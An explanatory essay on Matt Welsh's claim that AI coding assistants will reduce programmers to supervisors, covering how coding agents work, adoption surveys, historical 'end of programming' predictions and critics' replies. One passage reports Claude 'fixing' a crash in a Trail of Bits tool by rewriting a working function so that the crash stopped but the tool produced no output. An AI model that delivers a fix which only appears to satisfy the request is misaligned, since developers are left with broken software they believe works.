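# Will AI coding assistants make programming obsolete? The argument that humans will only supervise, and its critics

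## What programmers do and what coding assistants do

AI coding assistants are tools that use a large language model to suggest, write or change program code. The early ones, from 2021 and 2022, finished the line a programmer was typing. Current ones can take a written task, work on it without supervision and return a complete change to a program. Some computer scientists, such as Matt Welsh in his early 2023 essay "The End of Programming", conclude that people will soon stop programming. Others answer that writing code has always been only one part of making software.

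### From a request to a release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers cancel an order. Customers want their money back without having to phone. The warehouse staff don't want to unpack boxes, and the accountant wants to match every refund to a payment. The program's *requirements* are what these people want it to achieve. Requirements tend to be vague, and they often conflict. For example, customers would like to be able to cancel right up to delivery, but the warehouse staff would like a much earlier cut-off.

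Someone has to settle the conflict and write a *specification*, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check the program against. For example, the shop might let a customer cancel a paid order until the warehouse packs it. The shop would then refund the full price, once, to the card used for payment and put the items back on sale. After packing, it would refuse the request. The original request for a cancel button didn't include several of these decisions, such as what to do with the stock.

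*Design* comes next: how to build the thing. The developer has to choose which part of the shop's software will keep track of an order's status, and what should happen if the payment company's computers fail to answer halfway through a refund. Only then does anyone need to write *code*, the text that the computer executes. In the programming language Python the core of the feature could look like this:

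```
def cancel(order):
    if order.status != "paid":
        return "This order can no longer be cancelled."
    refund(order)
    restock(order)
    order.status = "cancelled"
```

The sign `!=` means "is not", so the function stops with a message unless the order is paid and still waiting. If it is, the function refunds the money, returns the items to stock and records the new status.

The developer writes *tests* to check the code. A *test suite* is a set of example runs with expected results, which a computer can repeat after every change. One test would cancel a paid order and check for one refund. Another would try to cancel a packed order and check that there was no refund, and a third would cancel a paid order twice and check that there was only one refund.

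On most teams, several people change the same code at the same time, so they follow a routine for combining their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the steps. The team describes a task in an *issue*, an entry on a shared list. A developer takes it on, works on a separate copy of the code called a *branch*, and records the changes there in bundles called *commits*. The developer then submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code base. Colleagues *review* it, ask for alterations if they see a problem, and then *merge* it into the main version. Later, the team packages the project as a *release*, a numbered version for users.

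The next stage is *maintenance*, which lasts as long as anyone uses the software. If the shop starts selling gift cards, for example, a refund "to the card that paid" no longer covers every order. Someone, often not the original author, has to work out why the code is the way it is and change it without breaking anything else. Real projects also move back and forth between stages. For example, programmers often notice that the specification doesn't cover a double cancellation only when they write the test for it.

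People use several overlapping names for this work. *Coding* is writing program text, such as the six lines above. *Programming* also includes designing the program, testing it and finding faults. *Software engineering* is broader still. Kang and Shaw (2024), two Carnegie Mellon computer scientists, define it in *tl;dr* as the part of computer science that uses the most systematic knowledge available to solve people's computing problems practically and at a reasonable cost. In their account, it covers a system from the first idea to its retirement, and includes programming as well as working out what problem the software should solve, resolving trade-offs, and complying with policies and standards.

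Kang and Shaw were arguing against the idea that AI will make their field obsolete, and their broad definition helps their case, because a tool could write every line of code and still leave most of the listed work undone. But the list fits what happened in the shop, where most of the decisions came before or after the code was written. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who quotes the definition in a 2026 blog post, says people outside the profession use "programming" and "software engineering" interchangeably, so a headline about the end of programming can mean very different things.

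### How a language model writes code

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers adjust them using a huge body of text, including public code, until the function predicts well which *token* (a word or a piece of one) comes next. To write code, a computer feeds the model the text so far, gets back a probability for each possible next token, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. After `if order.status !=` a quotation mark is very likely, and if the shop's specification appears earlier in the text, `paid` is likely to follow it. After this initial training, developers train the model further on tasks with checkable results, for instance by reinforcing output that passes tests. But generating code doesn't run it, so a model on its own can produce code that looks right and fails, and the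 fault is found only when a person or other software runs the code.

### Three generations of tool

Demirer and colleagues sort coding assistants into three generations, according to how much of the work the developer hands over.

With *autocomplete*, the developer types and the tool suggests what comes next. GitHub Copilot, the first such tool in wide use, appeared as a preview in 2021 and became generally available in June 2022. A developer who types `def cancel(order):` may see a suggestion for the whole function and can accept it or keep typing. People still do everything else in the shop example. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many developers also asked chatbots for code and pasted the answers into their files. Demirer and colleagues leave this practice out of their scheme because chatbots serve so many other purposes.

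In early 2025, developers began to work alongside *coding agents*, which are coding assistants that take a task and then read files, edit code and run programs by themselves. For example, a developer might ask an agent to add a way to cancel orders, watch as it changes several files, and approve or reject its steps. The developer remains responsible for adding the result to the code base. Some agents, such as Cursor, run inside the editor where the developer writes code. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, run from a command line.

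The newest generation works alone on an assigned task. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that developers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote computer, finds and edits the relevant code, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request. It then notifies the developer, who can merge the change or send it back. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, such agents can produce everything up to and including the pull request, while people still assemble projects and put out releases. The two generations of agent overlap. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, and the difference is mostly the size of the task and how closely the developer watches.

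### Inside an agent's loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, an ordinary program that surrounds it. The model only produces text. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools for actions such as searching files, editing them or running a command. When the model's output contains a tool request in a fixed format, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text it sends the model next. Depending on the settings, it may ask the developer for permission first. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete.

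For the shop's feature, a short run could go like this:

1. The agent searches the code base for "order" and opens the files that define an order's statuses and handle refunds. Many projects also keep a guidance file, with the project's conventions and commands, which the harness includes automatically.
2. It writes a plan: add a cancel function, connect it to a button, add three tests.
3. It edits the files. Its first version of the function refuses a cancellation only if the order's status is "packed".
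4. It runs the test suite. Two of the new tests pass. The one that cancels the same order twice fails, with two refunds instead of one. After the first cancellation the status is "cancelled", which is not "packed", so the function pays out again.
5. The failure message goes back to the model, and the agent revises the function so that it accepts only orders whose status is "paid". All tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished.

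The first version would also have refunded orders that had already shipped. The revision fixed this fault too, although nobody had written a test for it. Without the double-cancellation test, the agent would have stopped at step 4 and left both faults in the code.

Real runs are longer. The text that passes through the model often grows to tens of thousands of tokens, according to Robbes and colleagues. A model can take in only a limited amount at once, which is one reason an agent searches a large code base for the relevant parts instead of loading all of it. Developers choose how much of this they see. A cautious developer approves each action, while a trusting one sets the harness to accept them all.

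### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

*Vibe coding*, the term for one end of the range, means asking an AI for a program and accepting the result without reading or properly checking the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined it in February 2025 for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* describes how Karpathy pastes any error message back in without comment and, if that does not help, asks for random changes until the error goes away. A shop owner is vibe coding if they press the new cancel button once, see a refund arrive and publish the feature.

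*Agentic engineering* means building software through coding agents while a human directs the work, checks it and takes responsibility for the result. In *Agentic Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes experienced developers who write a specification before they prompt, review every change and run test suites. Some people use the term "vibe coding" for any use of AI to write code. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison argues for keeping that term for unreviewed, prototype-quality code, to distinguish it from code that someone has brought up to a professional standard.

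In practice, much work falls between vibe coding and agentic engineering, and programmers can drift from one toward the other. By May 2026, Willison had admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) to no longer reviewing every line that agents wrote, even for software that other people would depend on. Willison compares this to using a service built by another team in a large company, whose code one reads only when something goes wrong, but is uneasy about the comparison because the other team, unlike an agent, has a reputation to lose.

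### How widely developers use agents

Most professional developers now use coding agents. JetBrains, a software company that sells such tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower use in an April 2026 poll. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 40% of developers used agents daily. Among all respondents the share was 37%, up from 14% in the site's 2025 survey. A few months of growth probably cannot explain the whole gap between 40% and 68%. The two companies also surveyed different people, and JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another".

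Developers use AI most for work on the code itself. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers who work with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and 61% use it to find and fix faults. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that are already serving users. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the respondents are volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels.

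JetBrains also asked its respondents how they had produced the previous month's code. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, agents wrote about 47% of it outright, while developers wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% with none. The shares add up to more than 100% because people answered in ranges and JetBrains took the midpoints. One in five developers wrote no code without AI.

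### What could become obsolete

These figures mostly concern *hand-coding*, writing program text oneself. This is one of three things people may mean by "programming" when they ask whether it will become obsolete. Hand-coding is already declining, though unevenly, and developers who work mainly in the older languages C and C++ still write 38% of their code without AI.

*Programming skill*, the ability to design, read and reason about programs, could outlast hand-coding. A person who never types a line of code may still need it to notice that a check for "packed" lets a shipped order through. Whether anyone will need to catch such errors depends on how reliable the agents become and what other ways there are to check their work.

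The *programming occupation*, paid work as a programmer or software engineer, depends on economics as well as technology. If one skilled person with a team of agents can do what ten people did before, the occupation may shrink even though the skill is worth more. But if software becomes so cheap that people want ten times as much of it, there may be as many jobs as before, held by people who no longer write code by hand.

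## The claim that humans will only supervise

In January 2023, Matt Welsh published "The End of Programming," a two-page essay in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. He had been a computer science professor at Harvard and an engineering director at Google, and was now running Fixie.ai, a startup that built AI tools for software teams. The New Stack's *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023) pointed out that this gave him a commercial interest in being right.

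### Two predictions in one essay

Welsh learned computer science as a craft in which people turn ideas into programs that other people can read. He expects the world to still run on program code in the future, but with AI writing all of it and humans "relegated to, at best, a supervisory role".

He also makes a more radical prediction, which can be called the *no-program thesis*. He expects trained AI systems to replace most programmed software, except in very specialized applications. Someone who wants a task done would show a model a few good examples of it, and neither a human nor a machine would write a program. The two predictions fit together because he expects an AI to write any "simple" programs that people still need.

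Readers mostly remembered the part about AI writing code. In *Large Language Models and The End of Programming*, a talk at Harvard later in 2023, Welsh complained that they had misread him. He meant "something much worse", that people would tell a model what they wanted and get the result with "no program step" in between. The first prediction can come true without the second, and so far AI has written code without eliminating the program step. In 2026, JetBrains's respondents credited coding agents with nearly half of their code.

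### The supervisory-role argument in steps

Welsh doesn't set out his reasoning formally, but the argument about supervision needs these steps:

1. AI will be able to write nearly all program code.
2. What is then left for humans is to direct the AI and check its work.
3. Directing and checking are not programming.
4. So programming will be obsolete.

The essay argues for premise 1, states premise 2 in the phrase about a supervisory role, and assumes premise 3. Much of the argument depends on how one reads premise 3.

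The claim that humans will only supervise may just be a point about the word "programming". If programming means writing code by hand, then directing an agent is not programming, and the claim follows easily but means only that people will stop typing code. Welsh does limit his claim in places to programming "in the conventional sense". Other people use the word more broadly. The introduction to Lorica and Welsh (2024), *Generative AI in the Real World*, a podcast conversation, describes programming as telling a computer what you want it to do, whether in C or in a human language, and that definition includes directing an agent.

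Premise 3 could also mean that directing and checking don't require programming skill. This would make the conclusion much more important, both for students choosing a degree and for people who already write code, but it needs evidence. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a case study of one expert who built and deployed a product with agents, suggests the opposite. The expert read little of the code, but supervised the agents by drawing on years of knowledge about design, architecture and validation. A study of one expert can't show that a beginner would have failed. Still, in a February 2023 talk covered by The New Stack, Welsh himself expected that in the near future humans with programming ability would read the AI's code and make sure that it worked.

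### The processor analogy

Welsh supports the prediction mainly with a comparison to hardware. He writes that the earliest computer scientists believed all their successors would need to understand semiconductors, binary arithmetic and processor design. He is willing to bet that 99% of people who write software today have almost no idea how a processor works. By extension, he expects future computer scientists to struggle to write Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list.

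Programmers can ignore the processor largely because of the *compiler*, a program that translates their code into the processor's instructions. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security company Trail of Bits, explains that a compiler may rearrange the work to save time but is guaranteed to keep the program's meaning. If it changes the meaning, it has a bug.

Language models come with no such guarantee. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that this is because no document defines what a prompt means, whereas a Java programmer can rely on all 892 pages of the language's definition. Critics often blame randomness instead, since the same prompt can produce different code each time. The paper responds with a thought experiment about a compiler that chooses at random which of the processor's small storage slots to use for each value. Its output would differ on every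 run, but every version would still do what the programmer wrote. A language model with its randomness turned off would give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but that answer could still be wrong.

In the online shop example, "Let customers cancel their orders" describes equally well a program that refunds only unpacked orders and one that also refunds shipped orders. Even a perfect translator couldn't choose between them by being faithful to the request, because it doesn't say which orders qualify. The model therefore has to guess, unless a person has already specified the rule.

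Trail of Bits gave three leading models of late 2025 an input that looks completely precise, a C function that adds one to a whole number, and asked them to translate it into Python. All three wrote the obvious translation. But C stores this number in a fixed amount of space and doesn't define what happens when the result no longer fits, while Python makes room for a longer number. Which behavior is right depends on what the original programmer expected at that limit, which the code doesn't record. The example is a little unfair to the models, because the two versions agree on every input for which C defines an answer. But it shows that even code can leave its author's intention open, and most prompts are far vaguer than code.

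A mistake in the same company's work had larger consequences. A developer asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that looks for copied code. Claude blamed a function that looked risky and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac treated as the same name. Claude's useless repair met the request to stop the crash, just as the right one would have. The programmer who had written the function found the problem by running the tool and its tests.

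*But LLMs are not deterministic!* defends the comparison anyway, arguing that its point was always abstraction, since compilers let programmers stop thinking in machine instructions and language models let them express their intent in ordinary language. On this view, engineers also build things out of unreliable parts all the time. Both points are fair, but they aren't enough to support Welsh's claim. An engineer who uses unreliable parts has to know how they fail and add safeguards. Programmers can forget about the processor because they almost never have to do this for it.

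Welsh gave a better answer in his Harvard talk, where he compared a model to a bright student hired as an intern rather than to a compiler. Companies manage with interns even though nobody can prove that they will do every task correctly. He later told Communications of the ACM that instructing a model would be like asking someone to pick up grapefruit at the store, without listing the steps. This is close to how developers now use agents. But anyone can see whether the shopper brought back grapefruit. If the store's software sometimes pays a refund twice, nobody may notice until the accountant checks the books, and a supervisor who wants to catch the error sooner has to know what to look for.

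### From pictures to programs

Welsh also cites the speed of progress in image generation. He points doubters to DALL-E, OpenAI's system for making pictures from descriptions. The second version came out only 15 months after the first and was far better.

On its own this was weak evidence, because progress on images need not carry over to code. A picture of a cat can be good in many ways, and small errors seldom matter, but one wrong word in the shop's cancel function determines whether customers get refunds for shipped orders.

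The forecast for code turned out better than the reasoning behind it. In January 2023, Welsh said that AI was quite far from turning purely English descriptions into code, and he was thinking of the next decade or so (Farrow and Welsh, *Interview with Matt Welsh*, 2023). Less than three years later, some experienced programmers had stopped coding by hand. *November Inflection* quotes one of them, Adam Tornhill, who stopped in late 2025 after almost four decades and has directed agents since. Anyone defending premise 1 today can cite what agents do, without relying on the pictures.

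### The case from cost and human weakness

In his 2023 talks, Welsh added an argument that isn't in the essay. He told the Harvard audience that computer science has always assumed humans would write, maintain and understand programs, and that humans are terrible at all three. He showed the same small simulation in Fortran from 1957, in BASIC and in the modern language Rust, and found no version easy to read. He concluded that fifty years of research on programming languages had done "effectively nothing" to solve the problem.

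That is an exaggeration, as Welsh's own comments show. In the interview with Rik Farrow, he said that a Rust program that compiles is probably correct, at least in the sense that it can't contain certain common memory and type errors. Farrow said that Rust removes about 67% of typical C and C++ vulnerabilities. Languages like Rust may still be hard to read, but programmers using them make fewer dangerous mistakes.

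Welsh also compared costs. The slides for Welsh (2023), *Large language models and the end of programming*, put a Silicon Valley engineer at $312,000 a year including benefits, or $1,200 per working day. They assume that the engineer adds about 100 finished lines of code a day, at ten tokens per line, and that GPT-3 cost two cents per thousand tokens. Welsh calculated that the AI would cost 12 cents a day, one ten-thousandth of the human cost, although his inputs give two cents.

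The slip matters much less than what the comparison leaves out. It includes the cost of the finished text, but not of the tokens a model has to read first or the attempts that fail. Welsh explained in the talk that an engineer's daily output is so small because much of the day goes to meetings, waiting for other people, figuring out what to do, and writing code that reviewers reject. The $1,200 pays for that work too. Generating code cheaply saves part of that money, and how much depends on who does the other work.

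For the rest, Welsh described a future team in which a human product manager writes down what the software should do, AI produces the code, and human reviewers check it "for a while". He expects people to eventually stop caring whether code is tidy. Programmers divide a program into modules, separate parts with clear boundaries, so that other people can understand and change it. Welsh told Farrow that if only AI maintains the program, it can be a mess "as long as it works".

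Farrow objected that modules also help people isolate a fault, speed up one part of a system or try out a small change. Farrow also doubted that the AI that wrote a program should test it. Welsh had suggested that humans might write the tests to serve as the specification. When someone at Harvard asked how to test code that no human can understand, Welsh called the human's place in the process an open question and said he had no great answer. So the early case for supervision leaves largely unexplained how supervisors would check the AI's work.

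### Results without a program

If the no-program thesis is right, there may be no code to check. Welsh stated the thesis most directly in the abstract of a talk at MIT, where he said that an AI model given a suitable description of a task will carry it out without anyone creating or maintaining conventional software. His favorite example is a prompt that asks a model to summarize part of a podcast transcript. He told Communications of the ACM that not even a room full of winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, could write an algorithm for that. He repeated the thesis in a later interview with Julian Wood, *The Death of Classical Computer Science*.

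The example is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the thesis. Nobody had a good conventional program for summarizing podcasts, so the model added a new use for computers rather than replacing a program. But six lines of code already handle the shop's refund rule. Fixie itself offered developers a programming framework for combining prompts with ordinary code.

A more developed version appeared on June 4, 2026, when Zhenfeng Cao, who works at an investment company in Shenzhen, published *The End of Software Engineering*. Cao describes conventional software as computing resources, decision rules in source code, and an environment that runs them. People write all the rules before the software receives its first input. An agent instead works out what to do while it runs, one turn of its loop at a time. It may write code along the way, but it throws it away afterwards. Cao sums up the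 change as a move from "AI → Software → Result" to "Agent → Result".

Cao supports this with an argument about complexity. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, and each pair either interacts or doesn't, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of interaction. For ten parts, that is about 35 trillion. Cao argues that the human mind has a fixed capacity while the capacity of models grows with computing power, so only models can keep up.

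The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't favor the agent as Cao suggests. Adding an eleventh part multiplies the number of arrangements by 1,024, so a model whose capacity doubled every year would need ten years to absorb it. Human programmers pick one arrangement instead of searching through them all, and they use modules to keep most of the parts from interacting.

A week later Cao revised and retitled the paper. *Agentic Software* (2026) keeps the argument but now says the old software engineering "is not ending; it is growing into something larger". In the future it describes, people state what they want and audit what they get. This is Welsh's supervisory role, except that the supervisor checks results instead of code.

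For many tasks people will still want a program, even if no human writes it. The cancel function costs almost nothing to run, whereas an agent that reasons afresh about every cancellation has to process text each time. A program is also repeatable, and two customers in the same situation should get the same refund. Finally, the accountant may need to show an auditor the rule that the shop applied last March, which is much easier if the rule is a line of code than if a model worked it out on the spot.

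Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, weighed such reasons for people who write small programs for their own use, for example in spreadsheets. Some reasons, such as the need to step in when the AI gets the code wrong, may fade as models improve. Sarkar considered trust a more durable reason. Someone who sees the function SUM in a spreadsheet knows that a fixed, well-tested procedure adds the numbers, and a better model doesn't by itself provide that assurance. The no-program thesis fits best for tasks that come up only once, such as cleaning up a particular table. Sarkar notes that there are many such tasks and that people often accept imperfect results in them.

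An agent has good reason to write a program for a repeated task and keep it. Cao's leading example of the new kind of software, an open-source system called Hermes Agent, does something similar when it finishes a complex task and stores the procedure that worked as a reusable "Skill". The no-program thesis is then no different from the prediction that AI will write the programs.

Another question is what counts as a program. Sarkar uses a definition under which people program whenever they specify future behavior instead of acting on things directly. If the shop's owner tells an agent how to handle all cancellations from now on, that instruction functions as a program and can contain the same gaps, whereas telling it to cancel one order is just a request. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (2026), based on a keynote by Robert Feldt, treats prompts, workflows and policies in this way. Feldt expects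 them to need engineering too, because they shape what a system does as directly as code does. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) likewise predicts that people will design, test and oversee the process by which agents build software.

### O'Reilly's reply

Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, accepts much of what Welsh predicts but rejects the conclusion. In an early 2025 essay, he wrote that AI ends programming only "as we know it today". Programmers once connected circuits by hand, then entered instructions with switches, and later wrote in languages that looked more and more like English. The number of programmers grew each time a familiar form of the work disappeared.

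O'Reilly also thinks that many programmers already work as supervisors. At Google or Amazon, programs deliver search results and take orders, and the people who write and adjust those programs are in effect their managers. Chip Huyen, the author of a book on AI engineering, told O'Reilly that "writing" once meant physically putting words on paper and now means arranging ideas. Huyen expects the meaning of "programming" to change in the same way.

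The history is open to the same objection as Welsh's analogy, because English prompts lack the defined meaning that every earlier programming language had. But here the objection supports O'Reilly's conclusion, because if a prompt leaves gaps, people who understand programs will be useful for finding them. O'Reilly told Communications of the ACM that users of AI tools still need a broad sense of how programming works.

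The reply is weaker on jobs. O'Reilly supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive and that the opportunities for using software grow twentyfold, so the world needs twice as many programmers. The twentyfold growth is an assumption, and if opportunities grew only fivefold, the world would need half as many programmers by the same calculation.

### Which premise each critic denies

Trail of Bits challenges the premise that AI can write nearly all code. In late 2025 the company found language models useful for new projects with clear specifications, but likely to make mistakes in old systems with poorly documented designs. This objection holds only while the tools have these limits.

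Cao challenges the premise that humans will direct and check the work. Cao predicts that agents will turn business needs into technical specifications and test the results, and that people will eventually only set goals and ethical limits. Welsh's phrase "at best" allows for this outcome. If it happened, programming would be more thoroughly obsolete than the supervisory-role argument claims, but for a different reason.

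Most of the other critics argue that directing and checking are still programming. O'Reilly points out that the meaning of "programming" has changed. Kang and Shaw count the remaining work as software engineering, and Feldt extends engineering to the prompts. Critics such as Daniel Yellin, who replied to Welsh in the same magazine, argue that someone must still specify the program.

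## Past predictions of the end of programming

Another reply to Welsh is based on past predictions and does not dispute his premises. People have announced the end of programming since about 1959, and there are far more programmers now than there were then, so the latest announcement is probably wrong too. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a computer science teacher who uses Claude Code every day, collects these announcements. One is a September 4, 1987 headline in the Israeli newspaper Maariv that called programming a profession with no future. The specialist quoted in the article gave reasons that sound current: new tools needed less expertise, and fewer American students were choosing computer science.

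Like O'Reilly, the teacher finds that the number of programmers grew each time, even as the threatened kind of programming became rarer. Whether the number will grow again with AI coding assistants depends on what caused the earlier growth.

### High-level languages

Early programmers wrote instruction codes and numerical memory addresses. In the late 1950s, Fortran, COBOL and Algol let them write something closer to algebra or English, and a compiler produced the instructions. Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues (2023), in *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*, recall that people hailed these languages as "automatic programming" that would end the need for programmers. The claim was more reasonable than it sounds today, because to someone used to binary addresses, a line of Fortran looked like a specification and the compiler seemed to write the program.

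COBOL's designers wanted a language that used as much English as possible and suited inexperienced programmers. A manager can read `MOVE amount TO total`, and some people hoped that managers would write such lines too, but they still don't. Whoever writes the line has to know that the total needs updating at that point and what should happen if the amount is missing. Mohammadi and colleagues write that after the spectacular software failures of the 1960s and 1970s, it was clear that programmers, analysts and designers were needed more than ever.

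In 1985 the software engineering researcher David Parnas considered whether automatic programming could produce the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American missile shield. He wrote that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. In the 1940s it had meant a program that punched the right holes in a paper tape when someone typed a short code. Parnas reasoned that if a specification describes the steps of a computation, writing it is already programming.

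### Fourth-generation languages and CASE tools

In 1981 James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, a book that helped establish the term "fourth-generation language". In such a language, the user describes the result, such as a list of unpaid orders by city, and the software works out how to find it. The same year, a small British company released The Last One, a program that offered the user menus and generated code in BASIC. Its creator said it would be the last program a human needed to write.

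The lasting products of this wave were spreadsheets, report builders and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They did part of what Martin had promised. A shop owner who once had to ask a programmer for last month's sales by product can now get them from a spreadsheet. But these tools also created new kinds of work, and demand for programmers rose throughout the decade.

Companies also sold CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which were meant to turn specifications into code automatically. In publicity for USE.IT, Higher Order Software described developers entering specifications on a graphics terminal. USE.IT checked them for logical errors, then generated the source code and documentation. The company argued that conventional projects write requirements, specifications, design and code in different languages, and that each translation introduces new errors.

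This was a reasonable diagnosis, but developers still had to write the specification, and checking it for logical errors can't show whether it describes what the business wants. For example, a specification for refunding every cancelled order, including those already shipped, contains no contradiction, so only someone who knows how the shop works would reject it.

Generating programs from specifications was easier in narrow fields. *Research on Automatic Program Generation* describes a project begun in 1971 to produce software directly from users' specifications. The project started with programs that convert files between formats, where a description of the two formats covers most of what the program must do.

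### Logic programming and the fifth generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason in logic and communicate in something close to ordinary language. The project cost about ¥57 billion ($320 million). Governments in the United States, Canada and Europe hurried to start similar programs.

Logic programming was the approach to software that went with these hopes. In Prolog, the best-known logic language, a programmer writes facts and rules, and an interpreter searches for answers that follow from them. Part of the online shop's cancellation policy could look like this:

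```
can_cancel(Order) :- status(Order, paid).
```

The rule means a customer can cancel an order if its status is "paid". The interpreter can use the rule to check a single order or list every order that qualifies, without anyone writing a procedure for either.

This didn't replace programmers, Mohammadi and colleagues explain, because most problems didn't fit Prolog's limited ways of representing data, and most of those that did were too hard for the interpreters. Ordinary computers from companies such as Sun also overtook the specialized Japanese machines before the decade ended.

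Other researchers had hoped to replace programmers with systems that stored programming expertise in knowledge bases, but by the end of the 1980s they aimed only to assist programmers. Charles Rich and Richard Waters at MIT had that aim from the start for their Programmer's Apprentice. The system was meant to handle routine details while a human made the larger connections and checked its work. Many developers now use agents in a similar way.

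### Software reuse

In the 1990s, people hoped developers would assemble programs from existing components. Government agencies set up free repositories with sophisticated search procedures, but according to Mohammadi and colleagues, nobody used them. A component rarely did exactly what a developer needed. When it did, it was often designed for a differently organized system. Developers were also reluctant to trust strangers' code.

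Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that reuse became practical only in *product lines*, families of similar programs that a company plans together. Once the shared parts exist, building another member of the family mostly means choosing options and adapting components. The planning takes skill, so product lines changed programmers' work but did not make programmers unnecessary.

That account understates how far reuse eventually went, since programmers now build on enormous public collections of code. In his interview with Welsh, Farrow recalled that thousands of programs stopped working when someone removed one small text-formatting function from npm, a collection for JavaScript. Reuse has spared programmers from writing a great deal of code, but they still have plenty to do.

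### How much the record proves

A count of past failures is weak evidence that the next attempt will fail. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. Four attempts without a success give 1/6, or about 17%, which is too high to dismiss. The formula also assumes that the new attempt resembles the old ones, and people disagree about whether it does.

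The count is also selective, because it includes only people who predicted the end of programming. *The future of programming*, an older survey in Communications of the ACM, made a forecast that has held up well. It predicted component libraries, automatic generators for common systems and, later, programs produced from a description of the desired function, and it concluded that application programmers would spend more of their time on analysis.

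The earlier tools left so much work to people partly because they were rigid. Each accepted only its own notation or menus and suited only some kinds of program, and when the result was wrong, a person had to find out why. Most of these limits don't apply to coding agents, which accept ordinary language, write in any common programming language and revise their code when a test fails. If no existing component fits, an agent can write one that does. The weaknesses of Prolog interpreters and component repositories are therefore weak evidence of what agents will be able to do.

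Parnas's remark doesn't fully apply to agents either. A prompt can leave out the steps of a computation, so writing one isn't necessarily programming in a higher-level language. Earlier tools also left work behind because people still had to decide what the program should do, but a prompt can leave out decisions too. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* calls this deciding the "mission" and everything the tools took over a "chore", a distinction close to the one in Frederick Brooks's 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". The post treats the mission's long survival as a sign that it will survive again. However, COBOL and spreadsheets weren't designed to decide what a business needs, so their history can't show whether an AI could.

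The record therefore supports different conclusions about hand-coding, programming skill, and the occupation itself. Welsh's view of hand-coding has support, since programmers did stop writing most of their programs in machine code. The record favors the critics on programming skill, but only as long as deciding and checking remain human work. The occupation survived because demand for software kept growing, but past growth does not guarantee that demand will continue to grow.

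### Welsh's three years

Some forecasts from the language-model era are specific enough to check. In February 2023, The New Stack summarized a talk by Welsh as predicting the end of programming "within 3 years". That period ended in February 2026, and JetBrains's mid-2026 survey shows that people were still writing programs.

In the article's quotations from the talk, Welsh gives a deadline only for a much smaller change. He saw no reason why Copilot wouldn't, "in a year or two, or maybe three", be able to write the rest of a file after a programmer typed the first few lines. This came true on time, and by May 2025 GitHub was offering an agent that could draft a whole pull request. Welsh had given the larger change about a decade, so that forecast can't be judged until around 2033.

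### Amodei's 90 percent

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The word "may" makes the second forecast hard to prove wrong. Amodei also said that programmers would still need to specify the application, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, although he expected AI to take over these tasks eventually.

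He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and those choices make a large difference. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the share at Anthropic about seven months after the forecast, based on public statements and private conversations with employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the company's own figure. Fortune (2026) gives a rough range for other businesses.

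In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million GitHub commits. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* reports the share of public GitHub commits attributed to AI tools. That share excludes AI-written code that developers submit under their own names.

| What was counted | When | AI share | Source |
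|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic | October 2025 | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code merged at Anthropic | May 2026 | more than 80% | Anthropic |
| Code in most other businesses | January 2026 | about 20% to 40% | Fortune |
| Python functions in the US | published 2026, from older data | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues |
| Public GitHub commits attributed to AI tools | March 2026 | about 5% | Conffab |
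| Code by surveyed professional developers | mid-2026 | 47% written outright by agents | JetBrains |

Amodei's 90% forecast was clearly wrong for software as a whole and too early for Anthropic. In the fall of 2025 he called it "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "many teams". Redwood Research thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, though the company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included single-use scripts.

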